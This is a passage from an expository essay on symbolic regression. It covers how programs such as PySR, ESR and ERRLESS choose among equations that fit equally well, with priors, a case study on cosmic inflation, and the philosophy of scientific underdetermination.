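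| Probability given to the test values | 0 | 7 of 7 |
| Accuracy of the single best formula | 1 | 6 |

The evidence does not support their conclusion, based on the first measure, that ERRLESS models the posterior more accurately. For five of the seven formulas, even ERRLESS's average prediction was worse than always predicting the mean of the test values. PySIPS did far worse on this measure because a few of its formulas give enormous values outside the training range, which distort the average. But if some plausible formulas do give such values, the average over the true posterior is affected in the same way. The experiment has no exact posterior for comparison, so it cannot show which program came closer.

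On a standard benchmark of 116 physics formulas, ERRLESS scored 0.924 for prediction accuracy, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.702 for an earlier Bayesian sampler. The leading evolutionary programs, including Operon, predicted more accurately than ERRLESS, though often with much longer formulas. Boussif and colleagues suggest that learning a whole distribution needs more training than the million evaluations the benchmark allows.

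In two of its errors, ERRLESS chose a formula that was shorter than the true one and barely distinguishable from it on the data. It chose ρ₀/cos(v/c) instead of the relativistic formula ρ₀/√(1 − v²/c²). At low speeds both are approximately ρ₀(1 + v²/2c²), but the relativistic formula becomes infinite at the speed of light and the other only at 1.57 times that speed. For the average energy of an oscillator, ERRLESS chose the classical law, k_B T, instead of the quantum formula that replaced it. The classical law accounted for 99% of the variation in the test data.

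Butterworth, Grigorian and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Deep Variational Inference Symbolic Regression*, tested a similar program, DVISR, on problems small enough to calculate the exact posterior. Variational inference means adjusting a manageable distribution until it is as close as possible to the posterior. DVISR's objective is the same J, but they derive it from statistics and train the network by a different procedure. In one test they generated 11 points from y = x² and allowed only four formulas.

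| Formula | Exact posterior probability |
|---|---|
| x · x | 0.361 |
| sin x | 0.314 |
| x | 0.306 |
| x + x | 0.020 |

DVISR reproduced these probabilities to eight decimal places. The points contained no noise, but the program assumed they did, which makes the first three formulas hard to tell apart between x = 0 and x = 1. DVISR was equally precise with seven forms, some of which had adjustable constants. When Butterworth and colleagues left out constants and raised the maximum length step by step to twelve symbols, the learned distribution moved further and further from the exact one. They have not tested DVISR on real data.

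These results confirm the mathematics but leave open whether such networks can learn the posterior over the millions of formulas that ESR can list. *VaSST* (2026) proposes another variational method, meant for datasets too large for samplers that change one formula at a time. ESR's list of formulas with one variable and up to ten nodes would be a natural test for all of these programs, because it shows which formulas a sampler should find.

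### Merging formulas that are the same

All these methods generate rewritings of the same equation. Counting them separately makes a Rashomon set look larger and more varied than it is, and can also change the probabilities. If a plus sign joins two terms at a time, a sum of three different terms can be written as 12 different trees and a sum of four as 120, while exp(sin x) has only one tree with those symbols. A sampler that gives every tree the same prior probability therefore gives a sum of four terms an initial advantage of log 120 ≈ 4.8 nats over exp(sin x). This is more than a tolerance of 3 nats, and it has nothing to do with the data or with anyone's view of which laws are plausible.

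A program can prevent some rewritings by forbidding certain combinations. ERRLESS, for instance, never applies a square root to a square. But its rule against an exponential inside an exponential could also exclude genuine candidates, such as θ₀^(θ₁^x), the fifth-ranked form for the supernovae.

ESR instead generates all the trees and merges duplicates afterwards. It uses a computer algebra package to expand and factorise each formula, and looks for constants that it can swap, combine or redefine. In θ₀ + θ₁ + x, for example, the two constants add up to a single constant, so the formula reduces to θ₀ + x. ESR repeats these steps until it finds no more duplicates. It still misses some, and *The functional form of galaxy and halo luminosity and mass functions* describes removing the rest by hand. A missed duplicate inflates the count of equations but does not affect ESR's guarantee, since the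 program just fits the same equation twice.

An e-graph, short for equality graph, stores many rewritings together by sorting expressions into classes whose members are all equal. An operator in the graph points to classes instead of to particular expressions, so a single entry for "class A plus class B" covers every way of writing A and every way of writing B. When the program applies a rule such as a + b = b + a, it adds the new version to the class and keeps the old one. If a rule implies that two classes are equal, the program merges them. A sum of eight different terms can be written as about 17 million trees, but an e-graph can hold them all with 255 classes and about 6,000 entries. Once the program has applied its rules, it can count formulas in the same class as one equation and show the shortest version.

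An e-graph recognises only the equalities that follow from its rules. Ordinary algebra does not make θx equal to x/θ, for example, so the program needs separate rules for adjustable constants. No set of rules can be complete, because mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide whether two formulas are equal in every case if the formulas can include sines and absolute values.

ESR has an optional numerical test that can find some of the duplicates the rules miss. It evaluates each formula at 60 fixed combinations of x and the constants and looks for identical results. All the values of x are positive, so x and √(x²) would match although they differ for negative x. Bartlett and Desmond therefore treat a match as a reason to look more closely, and the program does not merge the formulas automatically. *Zobrist Hash-based Duplicate Detection in Symbolic Regression* (2025) concerns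 a related technique, hashing, which gives each formula a short code so that a program can quickly detect repeats.

Redundant constants can also distort the ranking. Bartlett and Desmond give the example of x^(θ₀θ₁), which is x^θ₀ with a spare constant. Under one combination of ESR's settings, the redundant version has a description length of 17.08 nats and the simple one 19.43, so the redundant version ranks higher. The formula that Bartlett and colleagues originally published gives the redundant version 28.12 nats, and ESR's current default settings remove the spare constant. ESR now warns users against the faulty combination of settings.

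None of these methods merges near-copies such as θ₀x² and θ₀x^2.03, so these remain separate entries in the list even after a program has removed every duplicate that is the same equation written differently.

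## What decides which equation a program reports?

When several equations fit the data about equally well, the one a program reports depends on its selection rule, how that rule measures simplicity, and what the designers or users assumed about plausible laws.

### The elbow of the Pareto front

Most programs choose from the Pareto front. As the equations on it get longer, the error usually falls steeply at first and then levels off. Researchers call the bend the elbow or knee, and the usual rule reports the equation found there. PySR locates it by giving each equation on the front a score:

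score = [log(error of the next simpler equation) − log(error of this equation)] / nodes added.

According to its *API Reference*, PySR by default uses a setting called "best", which selects the equation with the highest score among those whose error is less than 1.5 times the lowest on the front. PySR's introductory page, *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, shows a front for 100 noise-free points from y = x₀² + 2.5382 cos x₃ − 0.5.

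| Equation | Nodes | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.43 | 1 | 42.35 | 0 |
| x₀² | 3 | 3.44 | 1.26 |
| x₀² − 0.28 | 5 | 3.36 | 0.01 |
| x₀² + cos x₃ | 6 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| x₀² + 2.46 cos x₃ | 8 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| x₀² + 2.54(cos x₃ − 0.197) | 10 | 0 | infinite |

The rule picks the true formula here. But if the search had stopped at eight nodes, the default would have reported x₀² + 2.46 cos x₃, the only equation within 1.5 times the lowest error. An alternative setting, "score", drops the 1.5 limit and would have reported x₀² from the same data and the same front.

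Desmond lists other ways to choose an equation from the front. Users can pick one by eye, fix the length in advance, or stop where the error on held-out data starts to rise. None of these methods has a rigorous justification, and they can lead to very different results. Programs also differ in how they measure complexity. Some use the depth of the tree or the degree of nonlinearity instead of the number of nodes, and PySR lets users count a sine as two nodes. Changing the measure can move equations on or off the front.

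### Data generated by a constant

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tested the default rule on data generated from a constant, y = 31, plus noise. They made 12 datasets, with 10, 100 or 1,000 points and four noise levels from 0.05 to 50, and gave each one to PySR and to the Bayesian machine scientist. The Bayesian program identified the constant in all 12, while PySR always reported a more complex formula, even with 1,000 points and little noise.

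The elbow rule could not have given the right answer, which was a constant. No equation is simpler than a constant, so PySR has nothing to compare it with and sets its score to zero. Every longer equation on the front has a smaller error than the one before it, and therefore a positive score. The rule can report a constant only if the front contains nothing else. With noisy data, some longer formula will almost always fit slightly better by chance. This argument does not depend on the number of datasets or on the test having come from the developers of a rival program.

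PySR did better in a second test, on data from the line y = −2.3 + 4.1x. It found the line when noise was low but reported overly complex formulas when noise was high. At high noise, the Bayesian program sometimes reported a formula that was too simple, but the resulting error was very small compared with the noise.

PySR's score also ignores the number of data points. Suppose the law is a constant and a program adds one superfluous constant to its formula. By chance, the squared error falls by a fraction of about 1/N, which improves the fit by about half a nat whatever N is. Description length adds a penalty of ½ log N for the extra constant, or 3.5 nats for 1,000 points, and a further penalty for the longer formula, so it will usually reject the addition. PySR's score has no penalty that grows with N, so any improvement gives the longer formula a positive score.

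The default has not changed since the test. PySR's *Features and Options* still listed it as "best" in July 2026, and the release notes for a new test version by Cranmer, Ashok and colleagues (2026), in *MilesCranmer/PySR*, list no change to the selection rule. But PySR prints the whole front, including the constant, so a careful user can overrule the automatic choice.

### Choosing by probability

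A program can instead report the equation with the highest posterior probability, which is the one with the shortest description length. This method requires a prior instead of an elbow. Leaving the prior out amounts to giving every equation the same prior probability, which Guimerà and Sales-Pardo point out favours long equations because there are many more of them. For example, more than four fifths of the trees with up to ten nodes that ESR can build for the expansion of the universe have exactly ten nodes.

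Minimising error alone favours complexity even more. It ranks equations as a prior would if it multiplied an equation's probability by √N for each constant, where √N is about 32 for 1,000 data points.

The k log n penalty is one possible prior. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo use another:

p(f) ∝ exp(−Σ [αn + βn²]),

where the sum runs over the types of operation and n is how often each one appears in the formula. They choose α and β for each operation so that the average of n, and of n², matches a collection of published formulas. This prior counts operations but ignores their arrangement. Like k log n, it therefore does not favour sums of sines over nested ones.

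The Katz back-off model, which Desmond and colleagues adapted from language processing, takes the arrangement of symbols into account. It estimates the probability of each symbol, given the symbols above and beside it in the equation's tree, from how often they occur together in a set of published equations. If a combination never occurs there, the model falls back on a shorter one. If published formulas rarely put one sine inside another, a nested sine gets a low prior probability.

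### The inflation study

Sousa, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal inflationary potentials*, compared two of these priors on a problem with very little data. Inflation is a period of accelerated expansion that most cosmologists believe took place just after the Big Bang. In the simplest models, a single field φ drives it, and the potential V(φ) gives the field's energy at each value of φ. Theorists have proposed many formulas for V but have only three measured numbers to test them against. The first is the strength of the early density fluctuations. The second, n_s, describes how that strength varies with scale, and measurements put it at 0.965 ± 0.004. The third, r, is the relative strength of gravitational waves and must be below about 0.028.

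To get predictions from a formula for V, the program computes ε = ½(V′/V)² and η = V″/V, with φ in units of the Planck mass. Inflation ends when ε reaches 1. The program finds the value of φ from which the universe grows by a factor of e⁶⁰ before inflation ends, and there it computes n_s = 1 − 6ε + 2η and r = 16ε. For V = θ₀φ², both ε and η equal 2/φ², so inflation ends at φ² = 2 and the earlier point is at φ² = 242. This gives n_s = 0.967, which agrees with the measurement, and r = 0.13, which is far too high.

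Sousa and colleagues scored every formula of up to eight or nine nodes, using two sets of operators. Set A includes sines, squares, cubes and square roots, while set B has a general power instead. They trained the Katz model on 45 published potentials for set A and 58 for set B.

| Selection rule | Operators | Reported potential | Predicted r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length with k log n | A or B | exp(−exp(exp(exp φ))) | 0.002 |
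| Elbow of the Pareto front | A or B | θ₀ exp(−exp φ) | 0.002 |
| Description length with learned prior | A | θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) | 0.00008 |
| Description length with learned prior | B | θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) | 0.0003 |

All four potentials fit the measurements to within about 0.25 nats of one another, so the data have almost no effect on which one is chosen.

The nested exponentials rank first under k log n because repeating a symbol raises the number of nodes, k, but not the number of distinct symbols, n. The program can write the formula as the reciprocal of four exponentials, one inside the other, which takes six nodes but only three distinct symbols, so its form takes 6 log 3 = 6.59 nats. The formula at the elbow has five nodes but four distinct symbols, so its form takes 5 log 4 = 6.93 nats and counts as more complex even though it is shorter.

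The winner also ranks first because of a choice of units. It has no constant to set the height of the potential, and it gets the height right only because Sousa and colleagues expressed V in units with a factor of 10⁻⁹, for numerical stability. In most other units it would need a constant in front. Its form would then take 7 log 4 = 9.70 nats to encode and the constant another 0.69, which would put it about 3 nats behind the equation selected at the elbow.

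The same study ranked three well-known potentials. The ranks below are for set B.

| Potential | Remaining errors (nats) | Rank with k log n | Rank with learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starobinsky, θ₀(1 − exp(−√(2/3) φ))² | −12.6 | 1,272nd | 12th |
| θ₀φ² | 31.8 | 8,697th | 5,401st |
| θ₀φ⁴ | 168.2 | 10,839th | 8,938th |

The Starobinsky model, one of the standard theories of inflation, fits the data to within 0.02 nats of the nested exponentials. But under the k log n prior it is 11.6 nats behind, or odds of about 110,000 to 1 against it, because that prior penalizes its form by 17.5 nats. With the learned prior it is 3.3 nats behind the leader, or 27 to 1. With set A and the learned prior, the gap is 1.7 nats and its score would put it fifth, but that search did not include it because, at nine nodes, it was too long. The quadratic and quartic potentials rank thousands of places down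 under both priors because they fit badly.

Desmond describes the training collection as containing almost all published theories of inflation, so a prior learned from it is bound to favour forms that theorists already use. The prior therefore cannot provide an independent assessment of the Starobinsky model. It also does not guarantee a sensible result. With its fitted constants, the leading potential for set A falls to minus infinity as φ grows, and would need further terms to describe a stable universe.

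### Theory as a tie-breaker

Scientists often know more about a problem than the data contain, and this knowledge can help them choose between equations that fit equally well.

Units provide the simplest check. If users of PySR attach units to their variables, the program by default adds a penalty of 1,000 to any formula whose units do not match. This check would exclude θ₀^(x^θ₁), the second-ranked form in both datasets on the expansion of the universe. If θ₀ has the units of H², raising it to a power that changes with x gives different units at every x. But θ₀x², θ₀x^x and the Friedmann equation would all pass, because x has no units and the constants can take the units of H². PySR can also forbid constants with units, which makes the check stricter.

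Known limits can exclude more formulas. For example, requiring the density of a moving object to become infinite at the speed of light would have ruled out ERRLESS's formula ρ₀/cos(v/c). Limits can break a tie only if they are not in dispute. In the study of galaxies, Desmond and colleagues counted a formula as compatible with MOND only if it had the limits that the theory requires at high and low accelerations. Discarding every other formula would have assumed the theory they wanted to test. Dark matter has no comparable requirement because it allows a range of formulas, depending on how galaxies developed.

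The most demanding check is whether an equation follows from established theory. AI-Descartes, the program by Cornelio and colleagues, generates candidate formulas from data and then passes them to an automated theorem prover with a list of axioms. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, the program may prove that a candidate follows from the axioms or contradicts them. Otherwise, it can measure how far the candidate is from a formula that does follow. *ERBench* (2026) calls this "distance to derivability" the program's main innovation because it lets users weigh agreement with theory against agreement with data.

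*AI Descartes* (2021) applied the method to five textbook formulas for which the axioms were available. The prover could derive only one of the fitted formulas as it stood. The other four contained slightly wrong constants, such as 0.5022qvr where the true formula is qvr/2. The program therefore checked whether each formula would follow for some value of its constant, and proved that all four would. A later program, AI-Hilbert, searches for polynomial laws that agree with the data and the axioms together instead of testing candidates afterwards.

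These five problems had known answers and settled theories. With general relativity and the standard ingredients of the universe as axioms, a prover could also pick out the Friedmann equation from 39th place, but the result would then come mostly from the theory. A strict filter can also reject a genuine discovery. Desmond cites Planck's formula for the radiation of hot bodies, which a program that accepted only consequences of classical physics would have rejected. The formula began partly as a fit to data and found its theoretical basis only later, in quantum mechanics.

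### Equations proposed by language models

Some newer programs use a language model to propose formulas, often giving it the variable names and a description of the problem. A model trained on scientific text can suggest sensible forms quickly, but it is also likely to suggest familiar forms more often, so the training text acts as an implicit prior.

*LLM-SRBench* (2025) tries to separate discovery from recall. On well-known formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, the errors of programs based on language models dropped suddenly rather than gradually. The programs' formulas were also wrong far less often than on the benchmark's new problems. Both findings suggest that the models had memorized the formulas.

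*LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the benchmark's 239 problems, which are designed to make recall harder. The benchmark's creators made 128 of them by combining known scientific terms with invented but plausible ones, and the other 111 by solving a known law for a different variable. For instance, Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², would become r = √(Gm₁m₂/F).

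Such rearrangements leave recognisable pieces of the original law, and the problem descriptions still provide hints. *A-SR* (2026) therefore warns that even this benchmark does not remove the risk of memorisation. The program it presents deliberately uses a language model's scientific knowledge to generate proposals.

Each of these problems has one right answer, so the results do not show which equation a language model would report when several fit equally well. A researcher could find out by running the model on the same data twice, once with the real names and description and once with neutral labels, and comparing the reported equations.

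One safeguard is to use the language model only to propose formulas, and to rank them by description length with a stated prior. The model's biases would then affect which formulas are ranked but not their order, though a law it never proposed would still be missing. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo recommend explicit scoring of this kind for all the newer methods.

### Is a simpler equation more likely to be true?

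Description length penalises an equation for both its adjustable constants and its form, and the case for the penalty on constants is much stronger. An equation with adjustable constants could have fitted many different datasets, so it gives less probability to the one observed. This penalty follows from averaging over the possible values of the constants, and Guimerà and Sales-Pardo prefer to count it as part of the fit. The penalty on form involves no data, so whether it favours the true equation depends entirely on whether the prior is right.

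Some preference for short formulas is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many formulas and their prior probabilities must add up to one, so very long formulas must on average get very small probabilities. But this does not determine how quickly the probability should fall with length, or how to measure length. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo show that no method can do better on average than choosing by posterior probability if the true laws come from the assumed prior, but nobody knows how nature's laws are distributed. Collections of published formulas are an imperfect guide, because physicists look for short formulas and are more likely to find and publish them.

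Preferring simpler formulas has better support as an aid to prediction. When the noise is high, an overly simple formula predicts new data of the same kind almost as well as the true law does. PySR's overly complex formulas for the noisy straight line could do noticeably worse.

Simplicity is harder to treat as evidence of truth when it depends on notation. Sousa and colleagues note that tanh φ has two nodes if tanh is a permitted operator and 13 if the program must build it from exponentials. The Starobinsky model needs nine nodes as a potential, but as a theory of gravity it just adds a term proportional to the square of the spacetime curvature. A symmetry can also make a theory conceptually simple even when its potential is long.

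Different measures of simplicity can support opposite conclusions from the same observation. In 2006, Boyle, Steinhardt and Turok counted potentials with the fewest inflection points as the simplest. They argued that the simplest models produce strong gravitational waves, so weak waves would point to a more complex and less likely theory. Sousa and colleagues instead measured the length of the formula and found short formulas that predict weak waves, with r as low as 0.002. By their measure, weak waves don't imply a complex theory, although extremely weak ones still require longer formulas.

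Guimerà and Sales-Pardo reply that a prior is at least explicit, so others can examine and replace it. They concede in their 2025 preprint that their own choice is "in a sense" arbitrary. The inflation study supports their reply, because its tables list the fit, the form and the constants separately. Readers can see that the odds against the Starobinsky model come from the penalty on its form, and can substitute another prior.

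The influence of a prior fades as data accumulate, but for inflation, more precise values of the same three numbers could never separate potentials that predict the same values, so the prior would still affect the choice between them. PySR's documentation openly states the elbow rule and its factor of 1.5, so priors are not the only explicit way to choose. But a physicist can use physical grounds to dispute the probability a prior assigns to each form, and there is no comparable argument for preferring a factor of 1.5 to one of 1.3.

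## Does reporting one equation hide anything that matters?

In the inflation study, four potentials fitted the measurements about equally well, and each selection rule reported just one of them. Someone who saw only that one could easily conclude that the measurements had picked it out. The general worry about such reports is an argument with three premises:

1. The data support several rival forms about equally well.
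2. The published report gives only one of them.
3. People read an explicit formula as a statement of how things work.

The conclusion is that readers overestimate how much the data have settled. Each premise is true in some cases and false in others. The argument also holds only if the rival equations disagree about something the reader wants to know, a condition missing from the list.

### Duhem and Quine

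Philosophers have disputed the first premise for more than a century. Much of the debate goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who wrote about scientific method in the early 1900s, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who extended Duhem's ideas in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* separates two problems that neither man clearly distinguished.

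Holist underdetermination arises when a prediction fails. A hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with others, for instance about how the instruments work. A failure shows that at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong but, in Duhem's words, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist.

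Quine applied this to all knowledge, which he called "a man-made fabric which impinges on experience only along the edges". He held that a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of the others. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that being able to do this does not show that it would be reasonable. According to the encyclopedia, the objection is incomplete because Quine counted the standards of reasonableness among the beliefs that people can revise.

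Contrastive underdetermination is the problem that a body of evidence may support some other theory just as well. Duhem also raised this problem, arguing that even if an experiment proved that light is not a stream of particles, it would not prove that light is a wave, because light might be something else.

A computed set of equations is a case of contrastive underdetermination, since the search lists the formulas that fit a given dataset. The holist problem also arises. For example, when the real galaxies fitted worse than the simulated ones, either MOND or the noise model could have been wrong.

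Philosophers often illustrate the contrastive problem with curves. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but still leaves infinitely many. According to the encyclopedia, little follows from this for most of science, because scientists seldom arrive at fundamental theories by drawing curves through points. Symbolic regression does fit curves to points, but limiting the length of the equations leaves a finite number of forms, most of which fit badly. The case for the first premise therefore rests on the specific rivals that a search has found, such as the 38 forms that rank above the Friedmann equation on the chronometer data.

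### Evidence from outside the dataset

In 1991 Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked a stronger claim, that every theory has a rival with the same observable consequences, so no evidence could decide between them. They pointed out that new instruments change what people can observe, and that the background assumptions needed to derive predictions also change. Two theories that agree on everything observable today may therefore disagree later. Some philosophers reply that the problem remains if a theory always has some such rival, even if the rival changes over time.

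Laudan and Leplin also argued that theories with the same consequences can differ in how well the evidence supports them. A theory gains support if it follows from a more general theory that has other evidence behind it. A correct prediction, however, may lend no support. *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (Norton, 2003) repeats their example of the hypothesis that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. Boys who read scripture do reach puberty, but this doesn't support the hypothesis because every other hypothesis predicts it too.

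This argument weakens the first premise in the case of the expansion of the universe. The Friedmann equation ranks only 39th on the chronometer data, but it follows from general relativity and some assumptions about the contents of the universe. General relativity accounts exactly for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that no earlier explanation had resolved. Norton stresses in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that Einstein's theory had no adjustable constants and so could not have fitted any other motion of Mercury. That success gives the Friedmann equation some support, although Mercury's orbit is vastly smaller in scale than the universe. It does not support θ₀x^x, which nobody has derived from a theory.

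Several equations can be about equally good on one dataset even when the evidence as a whole clearly favours one of them. The other evidence helps only where a well-tested theory covers the case. No such theory exists for friction in rough pipes or travel between towns, and for the motions of galaxies the theory itself is in dispute.

When neither the data nor a background theory favors one of two formulas, their ranking depends only on the prior, as it did for the inflation potentials. Norton criticizes Bayesians for this because he thinks they must either choose priors arbitrarily or get them from some other account of evidence. If a report names only the top-ranked formula in such a case, that choice reflects only someone's prior, including any preference for simplicity built into it.

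### Rivals that are easy to build

Norton doubts that philosophers' examples of equivalent rival theories show much. He sorts them, like pearls, into natural, cultured and artificial. The natural pairs arose in science, such as Einstein's special relativity and a version of Lorentz's ether theory that makes the same predictions. Philosophers built the cultured pairs from credible theories. The artificial ones include the claim that the world was created in 4004 BC with its fossils already in the ground.

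Norton argues that if someone can prove in a few pages that two theories have the same observable consequences, the two may well be one theory in different words. For example, Copernicus put the Sun at rest and Tycho Brahe put the Earth at rest, but subtracting the Earth's motion from every motion in Copernicus's system gives Tycho's. As long as astronomers consider only the relative positions of the bodies, there may be no factual difference between the two systems. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) named this line of reply in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*.

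The reply is correct for algebraic rewritings but not for the Friedmann equation and θ₀x^x, because their predictions diverge at high redshift and nobody constructed one to imitate the other.

Norton accepts that the evidence available at a given time is often not enough to single out one theory, especially in a new science, but he rejects the claim that this must always remain so. He argues that if two theories differ about the facts, they must differ in something observable, or the difference lies outside empirical science. Determined investigators should therefore be able to decide between them. He allows that the historical sciences may be an exception, because an archaeological site may no longer contain the evidence needed to answer a question about it.

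This is encouraging for rival equations, but deciding between them can take a long time. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson announced that they had detected the cosmic background radiation, which they had measured at a single wavelength, 7.4 centimetres. Textbooks describe this as the end of the steady-state theory of the universe, but by Norton's account the decision for the big bang became definitive only after about three decades of further observation and theory. An astronomer choosing a research project in 1970 needed to know that the steady-state theory had not yet been ruled out.

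### Rivals nobody has thought of

Many philosophers are not troubled by rival theories that merely might exist. Philip Kitcher replied "give us a rival explanation", so that we can judge whether it is serious enough to weaken our confidence. A computed set partly meets this demand, because its members are actual formulas with known scores. But a formula alone is not an explanation, and a cosmologist may reasonably give θ₀x^x little weight until someone suggests why the universe would expand that way.

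Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, thinks the demand misses a more serious problem. A rival that matches a theory only temporarily can still be a threat. This is so if, whenever scientists must decide whether to believe their best theory, the evidence they have supports some radically different theory equally well, even one nobody has conceived of. Stanford points to history. While Aristotle's mechanics prevailed, and later Descartes's and Newton's, the evidence of the day also supported the theories that would replace them. He infers that we are probably in the same position now, though he concedes that history gives only fallible evidence for this. Several philosophers have criticised the inference.

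An exhaustive search for equations solves only a small part of the problem. ESR scores every formula of up to ten nodes that can be built from its chosen operators, including those that would look odd to a physicist. But longer formulas may describe the data better, and a list of formulas in one variable cannot contain a law that depends on a quantity nobody recorded. The theories that replaced Newton's also introduced new concepts, such as curved spacetime, that no rearrangement of the old variables would have supplied. A published set of equations can therefore also mislead readers if they take it for a list of all the possibilities.

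Norton replies to Stanford that the full evidence can still favour a single theory even if there are theories nobody has thought of yet, though that theory may not be our present favourite. This defends the long-run success of science, but it gives little reassurance to someone who has to rely on the present favourite.

### Many analysts, one dataset

The premise that only one equation is reported is false for several of the studies described earlier. Bartlett and colleagues published a ranking with the scores of the runners-up, and PySR prints the whole Pareto front. The premise is more plausible when other people later quote only the top equation.

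Some studies have many teams of researchers independently analyse the same data to answer the same question, which gives some idea of how much a single result can leave out. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave one set of brain scans to 70 teams. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, the scans came from 108 people doing a task about risky decisions, and the teams tested nine hypotheses, each a yes-or-no question about activity in a particular brain region. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that no two teams prepared the data in the same way. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that such choices can substantially affect the conclusions, and they recommend that researchers run and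 report several analyses of the same data.

Results have varied more widely in the social sciences. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 161 researchers in 73 teams use the same international survey data to test whether more immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Breznau and colleagues followed every step of each team's work, expecting this to explain the differences, but the teams' choices in designing their tests explained very little. They also describe the first study of this type, in which 29 analysts used 29 different models to test whether football referees were biased against players with darker skin. The results ranged from modestly negative to strongly positive.

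Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, disputes the word "hidden". The immigration data contained two measures of immigration and six of support for policies, so the teams were testing several hypotheses and could hardly have got the same result. Most estimates were close to zero, which agrees with the published study the teams were re-examining. Much of the variation was also among results from the same team. The published study had reported 174 estimates, some positive and some negative, so its readers could already see the spread.

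Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer in *Reply to Engzell* that they wanted to reproduce a common situation, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. They say they had not set out to find the best test or to replicate a finding. Their position is compatible with Engzell's. Reporting 174 estimates discloses variation that reporting any one of them alone would have concealed.

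Some of the spread is avoidable. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, identify three pitfalls that contributed to the spread in published studies and suggest how to avoid them. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a newer paper on a brain-imaging method that uses near-infrared light, also links agreement to conditions that researchers can partly control.

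These studies support the second premise only by analogy. The teams differed in how they cleaned the data and in what they measured, whereas the members of a Rashomon set share both the data and the score. The studies also don't show that all the analyses were equally good, but they do show that one competent analysis can be a poor guide to what others would find. Whoever chooses which result to publish may also have a stake in the choice.

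### Two statisticians

The classic case for the third premise comes from Breiman, who imagined two statisticians fitting different models to the same data. Each runs the standard checks and is convinced that the model fits, yet the models describe nature's mechanism differently and lead to different conclusions. If only one statistician publishes, readers see one model and the tests it passed, with no sign that the other model would have passed them too.

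Standard tests can fail to reject a wrong equation. When Breiman simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled amount of curvature, the tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, starting from different random values. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on new data, and each described the data differently.

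Breiman insisted that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism", and he thought his colleagues routinely forgot this. In one study, a statistician used linear regression to look for discrimination in a university's staff salaries. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although the statistician had not checked whether a linear model could have produced the data. In *The Two Cultures*, Kass (2021) looks back on Breiman's paper and summarises his view that people frequently over-interpreted results based on models.

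This is an experienced consultant's testimony about statisticians, and only experiments with readers can show how common the mistake is. Specialists who search for equations are often more careful, as Reichardt and colleagues were with their formulas for pipes. The premise is most plausible for people who see the formula without its caveats.

### When the choice makes a difference

Suppose a chemist measures how fast substances A and B react, varying their concentrations from 1 to 10 units but always mixing them in equal amounts. Three rate laws, each with a constant k, then fit the data equally well.

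| Rate law | Rate when A = 4 and B = 4 | Rate when A = 8 and B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| kA² | 16k | 64k |
| kAB | 16k | 16k |
| kB² | 16k | 4k |

If a factory will always use equal amounts within the same range, reporting any one of the three laws hides nothing important, because all three predict the same rate for every batch. Reporting only one of several near-copies, such as θ₀x² and θ₀x^2.03, is also harmless within the measured range.

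The choice of equation matters as soon as the factory changes the mixture. With 8 units of A and 2 of B, the highest prediction is 16 times the lowest. Each concentration is within the range the chemist measured, but the combination is not. A reader who checks the variables one at a time can therefore extrapolate without noticing, so the measured range must be defined by combinations of inputs. Extrapolation in a single variable, such as redshift, is easier to spot.

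An intervention often creates a combination that the data never contained. If A is expensive, the manager may want to know what happens if the factory halves A and keeps B the same. The first law predicts that the rate will fall to a quarter, the second that it will fall to half, and the third that it will not change. Rudin advises against basing causal conclusions on any single model, and prefers to compare nearly identical cases that differ only in the variable of interest. The chemist's data contain no such cases, because A never changed without B, so this method would give no answer. That is safer than the definite answer a single equation would give.

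Reporting only one equation is most likely to mislead readers about mechanism. If the reaction happens in one step, the first law means that two molecules of A must meet, while the second means that a molecule of A must meet one of B. A chemist who published only the first law would be telling readers that B doesn't affect the rate, which the data don't support.

Whether reporting one equation hides something important depends on the claim as well as the equation. All three laws imply that doubling both concentrations quadruples the rate, so a paper can report one law and make that claim without hiding any disagreement. The laws in a set can also agree on a claim that is wrong, as happened with the simulated galaxies, but reporting the whole set would not have exposed that error.

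### The case for one equation

A single explicit equation is easier to criticise than a long list of them. Engineers can ask why a term is there and point to a pipe or a cable for which the equation gives an absurd value. Few people would examine 39 formulas with the same care.

A single equation is also easier to test than a list. If a cosmologist endorsed only the Friedmann equation or only θ₀x^x, a precise measurement of the expansion rate at a redshift of 2 could refute it. A cosmologist who endorsed both could claim success if either prediction came true. Mercury's orbit was such strong evidence for general relativity partly because the theory allowed only one answer.

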